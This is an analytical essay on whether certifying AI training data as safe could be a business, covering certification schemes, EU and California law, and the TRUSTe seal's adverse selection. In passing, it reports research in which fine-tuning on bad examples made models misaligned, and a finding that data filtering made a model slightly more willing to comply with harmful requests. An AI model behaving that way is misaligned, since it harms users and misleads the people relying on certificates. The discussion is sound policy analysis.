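Nobody has proved that harmless data produces an aligned model, but a company could still make money from a certificate that customers take as a guarantee of alignment. Apart makes the business case in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. The most capable models are expensive to build, and developers often train them on internet data that includes illicit content. Apart concludes that there are "strong commercial interests" in guaranteeing aligned outcomes, and expects these interests to fund work on harmfulness classifiers, human feedback and better fine-tuning data.

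The post gives no figures for the cost of training, the amount of illicit content or the price anyone would pay for a guarantee. A developer with an expensive model and dubious data has a reason to want the model to behave well, but the post doesn't explain why the developer would let an outsider confirm that it does. Whether the developer has a reason to do so depends on who suffers the consequences when the model misbehaves, and on whether a certificate would change what those people do.

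### Who would pay for a guarantee

Avoiding the cost of retraining is the motive closest to Apart's argument. Developers can't delete a document from a finished model, so if they discover a serious problem in the data, they may have to start again. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.75 million. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built took 0.83% as much computation as training their model. Ignoring the value of the discarded text, such a filter saves money on average if it lowers the chance of retraining by more than 0.83 percentage points.

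Saving this money is a good reason to filter training data but a weak reason to certify it, because the developer saves the money whether or not anyone else knows about the filter. Developers can also repair some problems without starting again. Wang and colleagues caused misalignment by training on bad examples, then reversed most of it with about 120 good ones.

Legal liability matters more for some kinds of data than for others. Possessing abuse images is a crime, so developers have a strong reason to remove them, though not to tell the public how many they found. With most other harmful text, a lawsuit would probably be about what the model did. Someone injured by bad medical advice would sue over the advice, wherever the model had learned it. A record of careful filtering might help the developer argue that it took reasonable care. But publishing a guarantee creates a new risk, because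 a customer or regulator could complain that the guarantee was false.

Corporate customers are a more concrete source of pressure, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell certification. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, writes that business buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they evaluate suppliers. Sigman works for Schellman, an auditing firm that assesses companies for AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. TrustArc's sales page for its own certificate, *Responsible AI Certification*, lists less "procurement friction" among the benefits. Neither source reports how many buyers insist on a certificate or how often suppliers lose contracts for lack of one. Sigman also describes buyers asking about governance in general, not about training data.

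Insurance provides better evidence of what matters, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the AIUC-1 standard, sells insurance for AI agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that it launched with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. The company later announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that the policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and made-up answers that cause financial loss. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, argues that risk managers at companies such as JP Morgan have to approve or reject AI systems without enough data, and that an outsider with experience of many companies can judge the risks better.

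To judge these risks, AIUC scores a company against its standard and tests how its AI system responds to attacks. The standard has no requirement about harmful material in the underlying model's training data. One reason may be that many businesses build their agents on another company's model and can't inspect its data. An insurer that only wants to predict claims may also learn more from testing the finished system than from reading about its training.

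A company can have a reputational motive to certify its training data even if the certificate means nothing. The best evidence for this comes from older "trust" seals for websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites research finding that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge higher prices without losing customers. A company can also measure a seal's effect by showing it to some visitors and not to others. Neither kind of evidence shows whether customers are right to respond to the seal.

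### What existing certificates attest

*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), published by the NTIA, the American government agency for telecommunications policy, defines a certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". Existing certificates have such different criteria that a company could earn one with data that would be irrelevant to the others.

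Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* is about the right to use the data. Every item must fall into one of four groups:

- material that someone with the necessary rights supplied for training under a contract
- material with an open licence that permits the use
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer owns

Fairly Trained also requires the developer to check the rights to data before using it and to keep records of the data in each training run. The same rules apply to any outside model the developer uses, including models that generate synthetic data. A safety certificate would need a similar rule because of subliminal learning. However, Fairly Trained's rules only establish permission to use the data, so a nineteenth-century defence of slavery would meet its criteria because it is in the public domain.

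Applicants to Fairly Trained describe their data in a written submission, and it may ask for more information before deciding whether to certify. Its published process doesn't mention inspecting the data. The first year costs $650 for a company with revenue under $100,000 and $6,500 for one with more than $10 million. Reading even a small sample of a web-scale corpus would cost far more than either fee.

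ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. Defined.ai, a company that sells training data, announced its certification in *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification, Strengthening Leadership in Responsible AI Data* (2026). The company says that this certificate and two others, for security and privacy, give customers "confidence in the integrity, provenance, and reliability of the data". It also describes its data as "bias-free".

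An audit of management can't support a claim that strong. It can show that a company has and follows a procedure for reviewing datasets, but the reviewers may still miss a great deal. A buyer who wants to know about a particular dataset needs error rates for that dataset, which the certificate doesn't include.

AIUC-1 applies to a particular AI agent. Outside auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Sigman writes that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The standard requires a third party to test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its purpose, made-up facts and unsafe use of tools.

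The July 2026 version, which AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces, has 51 requirements. Several concern data issues, such as how the company handles its customers' information and what the agent may read. Under the most relevant one, companies must check how the underlying model's provider handles data, personal information, security and compliance. No requirement mentions harmful content in the model's training data.

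AIUC-1 addresses misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a company may "implement or document" guardrails against it. Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and societal requirements. He advises buyers to find out what testing took place and which agent, model version and tools the audit covered. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit for the audit.

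In a reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC said that neither certification nor assurance should "imply a guarantee of safety". BSI, which carries out one of the audits, promotes the certificate more boldly. Its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, says the certificate helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. Customers are more likely to see that page than AIUC's reply.

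None of these schemes certifies that a dataset produces aligned behaviour, and nobody appears to sell such a certificate. To issue one, a certifier would have to train models on the dataset and test them, and the result still might not hold for a different base model or training method. AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the three for a buyer worried about misbehaviour because it includes tests of the system's behaviour.

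### What the law requires

Law in the EU and California deals with training data mostly through disclosure:

| Rule | Disclosure | Filtering | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Public summary, including measures against illegal content | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Report to the regulator on serious risks | One possible measure among several | Evaluations of the model |
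| EU duties for high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Data must meet quality standards | Assessment before the system goes on sale |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summary, including whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Not required | Not required |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission emphasises that the summary will help copyright holders find out what kinds of content developers used, which may explain why the form does not require error rates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's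 enforcement powers followed a year later.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in some other way. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the measures that may be appropriate, along with changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A developer could therefore sign the Code and choose not to filter, provided it controlled the risks by other means.

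Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks and measures before they release a model. They also accept that they should keep assessing whether the measures work. None of the other rules comes as close to requiring evidence of safe behaviour, and that evidence comes mostly from evaluating the model.

The Act has stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. These rules could force a provider to remove or replace data, but they are aimed at problems such as a hiring tool that has learned to prefer men. They do not require providers to check whether the data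 might make a chatbot deceptive. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 subjects that a developer must cover on its website, from the sources of the data to the use of synthetic data. One is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose, so a developer that did no cleaning could comply by saying so.

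Legislators first considered requiring a description of every dataset. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, they settled for a "high-level summary" because a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. The firm adds that developers might try to comply with one collective summary of everything they used, from which readers would learn very little. OpenAI's disclosure does group its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

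The law sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI explains that California would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court as a violation of free speech and a taking of trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force.

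### Reasons to stay quiet

Filtering discards data, and in earlier experiments this usually reduced a model's general ability slightly. A developer that filters privately can loosen the filter if its next model turns out worse than a competitor's, but one that has promised customers a strict filter can't do that without breaking its promise.

Disclosure can help competitors too. In its lawsuit, xAI wrote that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. California's lawyers reply that xAI hasn't named a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The judge who refused to suspend the law also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's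 *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute argues in a brief to the appeals court that users need this information to make informed decisions, according to the institute's summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

Developers may also fear blame for what they find. Amazon's reports of suspected abuse images brought it critical coverage, while companies that reported only a few attracted less attention. Researchers could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it, but companies with private datasets have never faced an equally thorough outside search. A cautious executive might conclude that it is safer to search less thoroughly and disclose little.

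Certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because they usually earn money from the companies they certify. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and auditing firms want repeat business. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high.

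AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a good reply for agents AIUC insures and losses its policies cover. It is weaker if a certified company buys no insurance, or if the people harmed have no claim on the policy. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing rare disasters.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Website privacy seals have a longer record than AI certificates, and the best-known seal, TRUSTe, shows how a certificate can come to mislead the people who rely on it. TRUSTe began certifying websites in the late 1990s. Its founders included companies that preferred private certification to regulation, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

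Edelman tested whether the certified sites deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs registered on websites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads to look for spyware. He compared about half a million popular sites. These are the results for TRUSTe and for BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter checks:

| | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified by TRUSTe | Certified by BBBOnLine |
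|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 | 284 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 | 3 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

A certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

$$P(\text{certified}\mid\text{trustworthy})>P(\text{certified}\mid\text{untrustworthy}).$$

For TRUSTe, the first probability was 874/516,183 (0.17%) and the second was 50/13,198 (0.38%). A customer who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

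Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's seal was easy to get because the organisation relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Only two revocations were reported in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change at a certified site. Revoking seals would have cost it money, since sites paid up to $7,999 a year.

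Edelman also checked old membership lists. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites eight years later. He had to assume that each site's recent conduct reflected its past conduct. If that assumption holds, the first members' good reputation may have helped to sell seals to less trustworthy sites.

One reasonable objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies, so a site could honestly earn the seal and still fail the test. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that ordinary users treat a seal as a sign of general good conduct. Another objection is that certified sites tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or registration forms,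 the association was weaker but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still attract worse sites than average.

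BBBOnLine's record suggests that stricter checks help, but the evidence is weak. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The thorough checks also slowed certification. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

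The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe. According to the FTC (2015), the company had promised to review certified companies every year but skipped more than 1,000 of those reviews between 2006 and 2013, and it misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, accepted stricter reporting duties and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC did not have to show that any certified site was untrustworthy, which would have been much harder than showing that a review had not taken place.

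TrustArc, which now owns the TRUSTe seal, uses it for its Responsible AI Certification. The assessment covers qualities such as "safe" and "fair", and TrustArc helps applicants correct shortcomings before it awards the seal. The old case doesn't show how careful these reviews are today, but a buyer would want to know how many applicants fail, how often TrustArc revokes a seal, and whether certified systems behave better than others.

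A certificate for training data could suffer from the same adverse selection. Customers can't inspect the data, the certifier may have to rely on the developer's description, and a developer with a poor safety record has the most to gain from a certificate. Even an accurate certificate could mislead customers. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, filtering alone made a model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a model certified as trained on filtered data could behave worse than an uncertified one.

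Researchers could check for this by repeating Edelman's study with models, sending the same requests to certified and uncertified ones and comparing how often each group gives harmful answers. This would not require access to anyone's data. Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and publishing complaints about the companies they certify. Liability would change certifiers' incentives more, since they currently lose a fee when they reject an applicant and usually lose nothing when they wrongly accept one. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications.

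### Whether safety should be a business

Apart's argument about guarantees is part of a wider case for companies that sell AI safety. Its post contrasts $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, figures that are now well out of date. One commenter objected that the larger sum already included work on reliability, oversight and clean datasets. The reply agreed and narrowed the argument to the claim that the AI safety field makes too little use of commercial markets. But if AI companies already pay for clean datasets, the funding gap is weak evidence of unmet demand for guarantees.

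Supporters of for-profit safety work have better arguments than the one about the funding gap. Investors can supply far more money than charities, and a product can reach companies that would never read a research paper. Once a safety tool is on the market, governments can require companies to use it. Supporters also argue that a company learns from its sales whether anyone needs its work, whereas a research group can work for years on something nobody needs.

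Critics reply that safety companies tend to give up their original purpose when it conflicts with growth, and that better safety products may encourage AI developers to move faster. Supporters answer that money and national rivalry would drive the AI race anyway, and that non-profits have distorted incentives of their own, such as pleasing donors and getting papers published. Apart shares some of the critics' concern. It reminds founders that investors invest for profit, and advises them to take investment late, keep control of the company and make sure its income depends on its safety work before they expand.

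The argument about honest feedback is much stronger for tools than for certificates. A developer that buys a classifier for abuse images wants it to find them and can measure at least part of its performance, whereas a developer that buys a certificate mainly wants to pass. Hundreds of companies renewed their TRUSTe seals year after year, but those sales didn't show that the seal was informative. For-profit certification would be more credible if the money came from someone who loses when the certificate is wrong, such as an insurer or a large customer.

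Governments could make certification compulsory so that developers with bad data could not opt out. The NTIA report records the worry that compulsory schemes favour large companies, because start-ups find them harder to afford. AIUC, which would gain from wider use of certificates, warns that if everyone relies on a few certifiers or the same tests, a single mistake could produce false confidence in many systems at once. A compulsory scheme for training data would also have the problem that nobody yet knows which data standard would make models safer.
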